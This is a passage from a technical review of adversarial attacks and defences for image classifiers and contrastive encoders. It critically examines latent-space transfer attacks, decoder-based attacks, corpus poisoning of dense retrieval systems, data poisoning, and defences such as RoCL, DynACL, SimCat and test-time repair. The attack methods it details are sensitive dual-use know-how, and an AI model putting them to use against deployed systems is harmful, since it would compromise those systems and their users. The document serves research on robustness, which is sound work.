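In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used PGD to attack the same classifiers in two ways, perturbing either the pixels or the latent code of a generative model that also receives the class label. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The hardened classifiers were trained on pixel PGD examples.

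| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, hardened | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, hardened | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples succeed more often on both ordinary and hardened classifiers. On ordinary classifiers, this is true only for CIFAR-10, where the difference is two points. The difference is much larger on hardened classifiers, but it doesn't always favor on-manifold examples. Classifiers trained on latent attacks kept at most 3.2% accuracy under pixel PGD. Each kind of training seems to protect mainly against the kind of attack it uses.

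The two attacks also had different limits. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, and the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the 0.1 limit based on the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that the decoded images can be far from the originals.

They therefore ran a second experiment in which both attacks had the same L2 budget. For each CIFAR-10 class, they calculated the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most and least. An ordinary classifier's accuracy was 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions with the most variation, 22% when it could use only the 500 with the least, and 5% when it could use all 3,072. Changes typical of natural images therefore lowered accuracy more at the same L2 budget. But the directions of greatest variation in photographs are mostly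 smooth patterns, so smoothness may matter as much as closeness to the manifold. The attacks were white-box, so the experiment doesn't show whether such changes also transfer better between models.

### Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) tested whether adversarial examples made with the VAE of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image generator, transfer to unseen classifiers. The attack encodes an image, then adjusts the latent code over 30 steps to raise a surrogate classifier's loss on the decoded image. With a ConvNeXt surrogate, the average accuracy of three unseen targets fell to 39.9%, compared with 53.3% under PGD. However, PGD could change each pixel by at most 10/255, while the latent attack had no pixel limit. In one published example, the latent attack's largest pixel change is 0.82, on a scale where a change of 1 would turn black into white.

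Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, added a pixel limit to this approach. Their method, LTA, also uses Stable Diffusion's VAE. It starts from the code of the original image x and adjusts it to minimise

−meanₜ[ ℓ( f(t(x′)), y ) ] + λ · meanᵢ[ max(0, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε) ].

Here x′ is the decoded image, f is an ordinary supervised classifier and ℓ is its classification loss for the true label y. In the first term, t is a random transformation. At each step, LTA makes four versions of the decoded image, resizes them to between 224 and 288 pixels and crops them slightly off centre. The VAE produces 256 by 256 pixel images and most classifiers take 224 by 224, so a change that worked at only one size would be of little use.

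The second term penalises every pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε, which is 16/255. This is a soft limit, because the attack may exceed it if the gain in classification loss exceeds the penalty. With λ at 10, the penalty is small. Pushing one in 20 pixel values 50 brightness steps beyond the limit adds about 0.1 to the objective (10 × 0.05 × 50/255). Lowering the surrogate's probability for the correct class from 10% to 9% is enough to offset that.

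LTA runs for 150 steps. After every tenth step, it blurs the difference between the current code and the original to remove local artefacts.

This method uses no contrastive learning. The VAE was trained to reconstruct images, and its codes contain little that a simple classifier can use. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear classifier on these codes reaches only about 8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% on DINOv2 features.

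### Results on unseen classifiers

Shaar and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tested them on nine classifiers. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, LTA had an average success rate of 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best earlier method. These averages include the surrogate, which both methods fooled every time. The table gives success rates in per cent for only the eight unseen classifiers. P2FA and BFA attack the surrogate's internal features, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model. The last column gives closeness to the original image in decibels.

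| Attack | 4 convolutional targets | 4 transformer targets | ViT-B/16 alone | All 8 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5 | 68.1 | 39.4 | 81.3 | 26.92 |
| BFA | 91.6 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 82.2 | 26.88 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 45.9 | 23.31 |
| LTA | 90.9 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 88.7 | 22.26 |

LTA's advantage comes entirely from the transformers. P2FA did better on each of the four unseen convolutional networks, which are built like the surrogate. On ViT-B/16, LTA succeeded 71.3% of the time, almost 22 percentage points more than BFA. Shaar and colleagues suggest that attacks on pixels and features overfit the surrogate's architecture, whereas the decoder tends to produce broad, smooth changes that affect both kinds of network.

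### Did the images stay within the limit?

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a simple function of the mean squared change. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared change).

If no pixel value in an image changes by more than 16/255, or 0.0627, the mean squared change is at most 0.0627² = 0.00394, and the PSNR is at least −10 · log₁₀(0.00394) = 24.05 dB. LTA's images average 22.26 dB, so some of them must exceed the 16/255 limit. An image at 22.26 dB has a root-mean-square change of 19.7/255, and its largest change is at least that big.

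Some of this difference comes from the VAE rather than the attack. Encoding and decoding an image without changing its code gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or a root-mean-square change of about 13/255. A limit of 8/255 requires at least 30.1 dB and a limit of 4/255 at least 36.1 dB, so the VAE alone exceeds both limits. Shaar and colleagues found that LTA's success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for every limit from 4/255 to 32/255, and concluded that attacks with smaller limits transfer about as well. A more likely explanation is that the penalty hardly restrains the attack.

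The comparison with P2FA and BFA therefore does not use equal perturbation budgets. Judging by the average PSNRs, LTA's mean squared change is almost three times P2FA's. The imbalance is greater with VGG-16 as the surrogate. In that test, LTA's average success rate was 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. Shaar and colleagues attribute this result to VGG-16's simple, generic features, but LTA's images also had an average PSNR of only 18.75 dB, a root-mean-square change of about 29/255.

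Larger changes can't be the full explanation, because DiffAttack's images also average less than 24.05 dB, yet they fooled fewer than half of the unseen targets. But DiffAttack is designed to keep its changes hard to see, which may reduce its success.

Shaar and colleagues did not clip images during the search because clipping and re-encoding would disturb the latent code. For a fairer test, they could easily clip the finished images to within 16/255 and test them again, or give P2FA and BFA a larger budget until the PSNRs match. LTA might well keep some of its lead on transformers, but the published figures don't show how much.

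### Which part of the method matters?

Shaar and colleagues also tested LTA with some of its parts removed. The success rates below are averages that include the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Version | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2 | 25.98 |
| Changing the code, no additions | 96.8 | 19.87 |
| With pixel penalty | 96.5 | 20.24 |
| With random transformations | 98.1 | 19.31 |
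| With blurring | 82.0 | 22.98 |
| With blurring and transformations | 90.3 | 22.06 |
| With all three (LTA) | 89.9 | 22.26 |

Changing the latent code alone succeeded more often than the full method but distorted the images more. The pixel penalty had little effect on success or distortion. Blurring kept distortion down but also lowered success the most. Random transformations raised success by only about one point without blurring and eight points with it, although Shaar and colleagues call them the main driver of transfer.

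Blurring hurts here, although smoother perturbations appeared to help CDTA and TI-DIM. But blurring the change to a code also makes it smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate smoothness from size. LTA's perturbations are smooth in any case. Shaar and colleagues calculated the spatial frequencies of the perturbations for 100 images and found that LTA concentrated more of its energy in the low frequencies than any of the earlier attacks did. They think this is why LTA transfers to transformers and succeeds against defences that try to clean an image before classifying it. Averaged over five defences, LTA succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for BFA, the best earlier method.

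That explanation is plausible, but larger perturbations are also harder to clean away. One could test it by running a pixel attack with a blurred perturbation, as CDTA does, at LTA's level of distortion. If it transferred equally well, the decoder would be just an expensive way to make smooth changes. (LTA takes 38 seconds per image, compared with 2 for BFA.)

In a small user study, eight people looked at images one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's, 19.0% of LTA's and 11.5% of P2FA's. LTA's changes are thus easy to notice, though no easier than P2FA's, even though LTA's images have a lower PSNR. The participants did not name the pictured object, so the study doesn't establish how often the altered images keep their true label.

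Despite these reservations, LTA shows that attacks can transfer well between quite different architectures without a contrastive latent space or surrogate. Testing whether a contrastive space would do better requires a way to turn contrastive embeddings into images.

### Decoding a contrastive embedding

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) built such a decoder in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* to see what self-supervised encoders retain. Their Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM) learns to predict the noise in an image from the noisy image and the embedding h of the clean one, while the encoder stays frozen. To decode an embedding, RCDM starts from random noise and uses h to remove a little of it at each step.

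A different starting noise gives a different image with nearly the same embedding. Many such images exist because the encoder discards information. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 numbers, while a ResNet-50 embedding has only 2,048. Any feature that stays the same across the decoded images must be in the embedding, and features that vary are probably missing from it. Images decoded from the usual embedding kept even the pose and size of an animal. Those decoded from the projection head's output varied much more, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the head removes information.

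To check that the decoded images match their embeddings, Bordes and colleagues re-encoded them and ranked 50,000 validation images by closeness to the new embeddings. The image that supplied the original embedding had an average rank of 1.00 for DINO, 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for a supervised encoder.

Bordes and colleagues then attacked a photograph of a dog with the fast gradient sign method and used RCDM to decode the embedding of the attacked image. RCDM produced a lion from the supervised encoder's embedding, but with SimCLR and SwAV it kept producing dogs until the perturbation was visible. They take this as a sign that self-supervised embeddings are more robust.

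This may not contradict the measurements in which SimCLR and SwAV lost accuracy under smaller perturbations than supervised networks did, though it seems to. The decoded pictures show only a few cases of a one-step attack, and they reflect the whole embedding, whereas a classifier's output depends on certain directions within it. Çağatan and colleagues found that a classifier can fail when its input embedding has changed direction only modestly. RCDM also learned only from embeddings of unaltered images, so it may decode an unusual embedding as an ordinary dog and hide some of the attack's effect.

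### Could an attacker use the decoder?

An attacker could change an embedding and decode it with RCDM. Bordes and colleagues edited SimCLR embeddings this way, though not as an attack. They took the embedding of a dog wearing clothes, found the numbers most often non-zero among its nearest neighbours, and set them to zero. RCDM then produced clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced these numbers with those from a second dog's embedding, RCDM produced the second dog wearing clothes.

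As these edits show, a faithful decoder produces an image whose visible content matches the embedding, which is a problem for the attacker. If the attacker moves a dog's embedding into the region for lions, the decoder will probably draw a lion, and a classifier that answers "lion" is correct. The remaining candidates for adversarial examples are images near the border between classes, much like the generalisation errors that Stutz and colleagues describe. The attacker also couldn't stay within a limit on pixel changes, because RCDM changes many details even when the embedding stays the same.

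Newer decoders avoid the second difficulty by using more of the encoder's output. Zheng and colleagues trained decoders for three frozen encoders: DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and SigLIP2, which learns to match images with text. These decoders use the features of all 256 patches instead of a single embedding. Each patch has 768 features, for a total of 196,608 numbers, as many as in the image, so the encoder need not compress anything. The decoders scored 0.49, 0.16 and 0.53, respectively, on a standard measure of how closely rebuilt images resemble real ones as a group (lower is better). Stable Diffusion's VAE scored 0.62.

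An attacker could replace LTA's VAE with any of these encoders and its decoder and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Comparing SigLIP2 with the masked autoencoder at equal PSNR would be a fairly direct test of whether a contrastive-style space improves transfer, though an imperfect one because contrastive training compares embeddings of whole images, not patch features.

The decoders could also introduce weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues note that a decoder trained only on clean features may handle slightly altered ones badly, so they add noise during training. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports that even small changes to the features can cause visible artefacts in the decoded image. An attack could exploit this sensitivity to produce unnatural pixels, and its success would then be weak evidence about the encoder's space.

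### The nearest existing attacks

No published attack on images appears to perturb a contrastive embedding and decode the result. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes embeddings to produce adversarial images, but these are embeddings of the words in Stable Diffusion's prompt.

The closest parallel is an attack on text search. Many search systems embed queries and passages and return the passages closest to the query. According to *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), their encoders are often fine-tuned contrastively. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder that recovers about 99% of a passage's words from the embeddings of its individual tokens. For each passage they attacked, they then trained a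 small network to change these embeddings as little as possible while making the decoded words as different as possible. They wanted a nonsensical passage that would still rank highly. Most attacks on images do the reverse, changing the embedding while preserving the content.

On one set of queries, 98.4% of the rankings placed the false passage above at least one relevant passage, compared with 89.9% for HotFlip, a method that replaces words directly. This standard is easy to meet, since random noise added to the embeddings reached 73.5%. However, HotFlip put its passage in the top ten results more often (68.2% against 43.4%).

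Li, Lupart and colleagues also tested the passages on four other retrieval models, where their attack beat HotFlip on most datasets. They suspect that it transfers better because the text it produces is closer to normal language. Replacing 30% of the words at random transferred better still, but left most of the original passage intact. They did not compare surrogates trained with and without a contrastive loss, so their results don't show that contrastive training caused the transfer.

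## Defences that use the contrastive embedding

A contrastive loss can help a defender as well as an attacker. Researchers have trained encoders on images altered to raise the loss, used an encoder's embeddings to look for attacked images, and repaired attacked images by lowering the loss. These defences all depend on some link between attacking a classifier and disturbing a contrastive embedding, so how well they work is also evidence about transfer.

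### Training on images that raise the contrastive loss

Adversarial training normally needs labels, because it perturbs each training image to raise the classification loss and then teaches the network the correct answer. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the contrastive loss instead. Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), makes two augmented copies of an image, a and b, and applies PGD to a:

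aₜ₊₁ = Π( aₜ + α · sign(∇ₐ L(aₜ, b)) ).

L is SimCLR's loss, with b as the positive for a and copies of other images as negatives. Training then adds the perturbed copy as a second positive for a, and an extra loss term pulls that copy towards b. The encoder thus learns to give an image nearly the same embedding before and after the attack.

Kim and colleagues put a linear classifier on the frozen encoder and attacked it through its classification loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

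| Training | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| RoCL | 83.7 | 40.3 | 9.6 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| RoCL, classifier trained on attacked images | 80.4 | 47.7 | 15.5 | 66.2 | 75.1 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.6 | 44.5 | 14.5 | 59.3 | 55.7 |

RoCL's encoder learned without labels and only from perturbations that raise a contrastive loss, yet it made the classifier much harder to attack. Perturbations that separate two copies of an image must therefore have something in common with those that change its class. The shared property may be general, though, since training on any strong perturbation could make a network smoother.

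The negatives seem to add little to the attack. When Kim and colleagues made the training perturbations by maximising a squared distance between embeddings, robust accuracy was 40.1%, almost the same as before, and clean accuracy rose to 88.4%. This fits Li, Wang and colleagues' finding that an attack on SimCLR worked better without the negatives.

The main objection to RoCL is that tests with PGD overstated its robustness. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that RoCL's accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack at 8/255 was 26.1%, against 46.2% for supervised adversarial training. The RoCL encoder it tested was also less accurate on clean images than the original, but that can hardly explain why the gap grew from four points to 20. RoCL's lead under L2 and L1 attacks needs the same check. Doubling the L2 budget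 from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered RoCL's accuracy by less than three points and the supervised network's by 13, which may mean that the attack on RoCL was failing to find the worst perturbations.

### Weaker augmentations and better robustness

Luo and colleagues blame the gap on SimCLR's strong augmentations. By their measure, training images differ from test images six times as much under these augmentations as under the mild crops and flips used in supervised adversarial training. Strong augmentations can also make images of different classes almost identical, for instance when two crops are completely black. If two images of different classes are less than 16/255 apart, no classifier can resist an 8/255 attack on both, because an attacker could turn them into the same picture.

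Contrastive learning needs strong augmentations to bring images of the same class together, so weak ones don't solve the problem. Augmentations of a fixed medium strength gave 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues' method, DynACL, therefore starts with augmentations at full strength and weakens them in steps until only flips remain, while increasing the weight given to the attacked images. A variant, DynACL++, adds a short phase of adversarial training that uses clusters of embeddings as labels.

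Both build on ACL, a method from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) that keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 |
| RoCL | 26.1 | 8.7 | 26.5 |
| ACL | 37.6 | 15.7 | 33.2 |
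| DynACL | 45.0 | 19.3 | 46.6 |
| DynACL++ | 46.5 | 20.1 | 47.2 |

DynACL++ has its largest lead on STL-10, probably because it has 100,000 unlabelled training images and only 5,000 labelled ones. DynACL++ matches supervised training on CIFAR-10 and does worse on CIFAR-100. If a defender has labels and adversarially retrains the whole network, starting from DynACL gives 50.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.0% for the supervised method. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) reports a further gain of about half a point over DynACL on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

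Most of the improvement over ACL came from changing the augmentations and the weighting, while the contrastive loss stayed the same. CDTA's encoder became a better surrogate when trained with similarly weaker augmentations, though its low-pass filter changed at the same time.

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, used similar perturbations to improve embeddings, and they state that robustness was not the goal. Their method perturbs one copy of each image with a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Each perturbed copy is a positive for its own image and a negative for every other image in the batch, so the step makes both kinds of pair harder. They report better classification of clean images for several contrastive methods, whereas RoCL lost more than seven points of clean accuracy compared with SimCLR. The difference may be partly because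 Ho and Vasconcelos use a weaker attack, and partly because they, like ACL, normalise clean and attacked images separately.

### Detecting attacked images

If natural images filled the embedding sphere evenly, attacked images would have no unusual place to go. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, checked this on the encoder's output h, where the theory is less strict. Their detector, SimCat, uses a frozen SimCLR ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and flags an image x if

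w · h(x) + b > 0.

Only w and b, 2,049 numbers in total, need training, so a few examples are enough. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, training on two pairs of clean and attacked images gave 77.3% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, where guessing gives 50%. Five pairs gave 82.5% (the figure in the paper's abstract is over 85%), and 50 pairs gave 94.2%. The same detector on a supervised ResNet-50's embeddings was 14 percentage points less accurate with five pairs and eight points less accurate with 50.

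Detection was harder on ImageNet, where Moayeri and Feizi used eight attacks, including PGD under two norms, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and attacks that warp or recolour the image. Accuracy was 68.5% with five examples of each attack and 79.2% with 100, four to seven percentage points higher than with supervised embeddings. Even the higher figure is low for practical use, because a detector that errs equally often on clean and adversarial images would wrongly flag about one clean image in five.

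It also had trouble with some unfamiliar attacks. A detector trained on seven of the eight attacks, with 20 examples of each, averaged 71.1% accuracy on the one left out. But when the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, was left out, accuracy was 51.1%, no better than guessing.

Moayeri and Feizi tested an attacker who knows the detector. The attacker adds a second perturbation, with an L2 norm of at most 2, to an already adversarial image so that the classifier still mislabels it but the detector labels it clean. The detector detected only 39% of these attacked images. Retraining the detector on such images raised this to 72% and left its accuracy in the original test almost unchanged at 73.6%.

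The recovery is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy for the defender. In the test, the attacker has to disguise an image that the detector may already flag, whereas a real attacker could start with the clean image and attack both networks from the first step. The published adaptive test also uses only PGD with an L2 limit.

Another of their experiments suggests how an attacker might avoid detection. In data poisoning, the attacker plants altered images in a training set so that the trained model misclassifies a chosen image. Moayeri and Feizi let the attacker compute these images using the same SimCLR encoder as the detector. Detection was about 85% accurate for two methods that surround the chosen image's embedding with poisoned ones. It was much less reliable for a method that places the poisoned embedding on top of the chosen one. A detector that uses only the embedding can't distinguish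 two images whose embeddings coincide, and Sabour and colleagues' attack is designed to make an image's embedding coincide with that of a guide image.

### Repairing an image by lowering the loss

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, noticed that attacks on a classifier also raise a contrastive loss, although the attacker makes no attempt to raise it. A defender can compute this loss without knowing the label, by making several augmented copies of the incoming image and comparing them with copies of other images. Mao and colleagues therefore run the attack in reverse. Given a possibly attacked image x, they use 40 steps of gradient descent to

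choose r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ 2ε so as to minimise L(x + r),

where ε is the attacker's budget. They then classify x + r. They applied this repair to classifiers that had already had adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one classifier per dataset, with an attack budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, repaired | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, repaired |
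|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 27.6 | 33.2 |
| SVHN | 57.0 | 63.3 | 53.6 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet | 27.8 | 30.9 | not reported | not reported |

The largest gains are under AutoAttack, which is odd because AutoAttack is the stronger of the two attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Mao and colleagues computed the attacks on the classifier alone, then tested the resulting images on the classifier with repair. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier, so most of the images in this test were clean. With an attack that always returned its best attempt, Croce and colleagues measured 59.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without repair and 63.9% with it, so the repair helps against an attacker who ignores it.

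Mao and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the repair. This attacker maximises the classification loss minus λ times the contrastive loss, to leave nothing for the repair to correct. A larger λ reduced the benefit of the repair, but it weakened the attack on the classifier even more, so the attacker's best choice was λ = 0. They concluded that the attack loses effectiveness whether or not the attacker accounts for the repair.

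Croce and colleagues used a better attack, which runs the repair, computes the classifier's gradient at the repaired image and uses it to update the unrepaired one. Because the repair involves random augmentations, they averaged over 16 runs. Accuracy with repair fell to 58.4%, a point below the same classifier without repair. The repair also made each prediction take about 400 times as long. To save memory, they used batches of 50 images instead of 512. The smaller batches could have hurt the defence, but their results for the simpler attack closely matched the published ones.

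Although this defence fails, the original observation still holds. Ordinary attacks on a classifier raise the contrastive loss, so the perturbations that change an image's class also tend to push its augmented copies apart in the embedding. Lowering the loss also restored some correct answers. Neither result would have occurred if the two kinds of change were unrelated.

But this link is limited evidence about transfer, because Mao and colleagues computed the contrastive loss with a small two-layer network that takes the attacked classifier's own penultimate features as input, rather than with a separate encoder. An attack that distorts those features will almost inevitably distort anything computed from them. Repeating the measurement with an independently trained SimCLR encoder would show whether the connection extends beyond one network. SimCat used a separate encoder, so its results are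 better evidence that attacks on a classifier also detectably change contrastive embeddings. A detectable change is still a much smaller effect than a wrong label, and neither result shows the reverse, that raising the contrastive loss changes the class.

### Robust encoders on other tasks

RoCL and DynACL train an encoder from scratch, which is expensive for large models. DeACL, from *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022), starts with a finished encoder f and trains a robust copy f_R. With d as a measure of the angle between embeddings, the copy minimises

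d( f_R(x), f(x) ) + γ · d( f_R(x′), f_R(x) ),

where x′ is an attacked version of x. The first term preserves what the original encoder learned, and the second keeps attacked images close to clean ones.

Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL to a DINO ViT-B using ImageNet, then tested it on several tasks with a separate linear layer for each. The attacks either moved the embedding as far as possible or raised the task's own loss, both at 8/255. Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions, up to a maximum of 1. For depth estimation, the table gives the error, so lower is better.

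| Task and encoder | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, DINO | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, DeACL | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| STL-10 accuracy, DINO | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 accuracy, DeACL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Cityscapes segmentation, DINO | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cityscapes segmentation, DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Depth error, DINO | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
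| Depth error, DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DeACL protects well against the embedding attack but hardly at all against an attacker who knows the task. The exception is STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that the original DeACL results looked better because the training and test images came from the same dataset. They also trained the robust copy with a budget of 4/255, half of what the attacks used, which may partly explain the failure.

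As with Çağatan and colleagues' undefended encoders, a small movement of the embedding can be enough to fool a classifier. DeACL limits how far an attack can move the embedding, but apparently still allows enough movement in the directions that change the classifier's prediction. An attacker who knows only the encoder can't easily find those directions, so DeACL could still be useful against attacks computed using only a public encoder.

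Developers who build on a public encoder have few simple ways to protect themselves. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences on a traffic-sign classifier against attacks computed on the public encoder. The AdvEncoder attack succeeded more than 40% of the time even under the most severe of 19 image distortions. Adversarially training only the added classifier left the attacks' average success rates above 50%. Removing 60% of the encoder's parameters reduced the attacks' success only slightly and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 30 points.

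Zhou, Li and colleagues' method, Gen-AF, adversarially trains the whole model but changes the encoder slowly and preserves the relative positions of clean images in the embedding space. It then uses clean images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness. They report a good balance of accuracy and robustness for ten self-supervised training methods. However, they assume that attackers don't have the finished model's weights, and Kowalczuk and colleagues' results show how much that assumption can matter.

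### Hardened encoders as surrogates

Publishing a robust encoder may help attackers as well as developers, because adversarially trained models tend to be better surrogates than ordinary ones for crafting transfer attacks. Awad and colleagues found this in *Defense That Attacks*. They trained 36 architectures and tested transfer from four small models to eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet images. The effect was strongest between adversarially trained convolutional networks, where the targets' accuracy fell to 9.0%, compared with 12.0% between adversarially trained transformers.

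One proposed explanation is that hardened models share features that correspond to visible parts of objects. For a picture of an ostrich, a hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example images.

The size of the perturbation also limits what we can conclude about defended systems. Awad and colleagues trained the hardened models with a budget of 2/255 but tested transfer at 16/255. Direct PGD attacks at only 5/255 reduced every hardened model to less than 13% accuracy, so the models had little protection left at 16/255. Defenders would learn more from a transfer test at 2/255, where adversarial training clearly helps.

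Publishing a hardened encoder could make attacks on unrelated systems easier. Awad and colleagues recommend that robustness tests also measure how well attacks built on a model transfer to others. All their models learned from labels, so this risk is still a guess for contrastive encoders.

Kim and colleagues report a rare measurement of how well attacks transfer from a hardened contrastive encoder, RoCL. They tested two supervised CIFAR-10 classifiers, one hardened with standard adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. Adversarial examples made by attacking RoCL through a linear classifier, with perturbations of up to 8/255, left the two classifiers with 69.8% and 64.8% accuracy respectively. Examples made on the TRADES classifier left the other with 77.5%, and the reverse attack left the TRADES classifier with 60.7%. RoCL was therefore about as good a surrogate as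 the supervised networks.

Raising RoCL's contrastive loss directly seemed to work far better, leaving the two targets with accuracies of 47.3% and 46.2%. These figures are suspiciously low for transfer from a contrastive space to supervised classifiers. Doubling the budget to 16/255 made almost no difference, and TRADES did slightly worse than under a direct attack on its own weights, which left it at 48.0%. RoCL's attack starts from augmented copies, so the crops and colour changes, rather than the perturbation, may have caused the errors. Testing the targets on the same augmented images without the perturbation would show whether they did.
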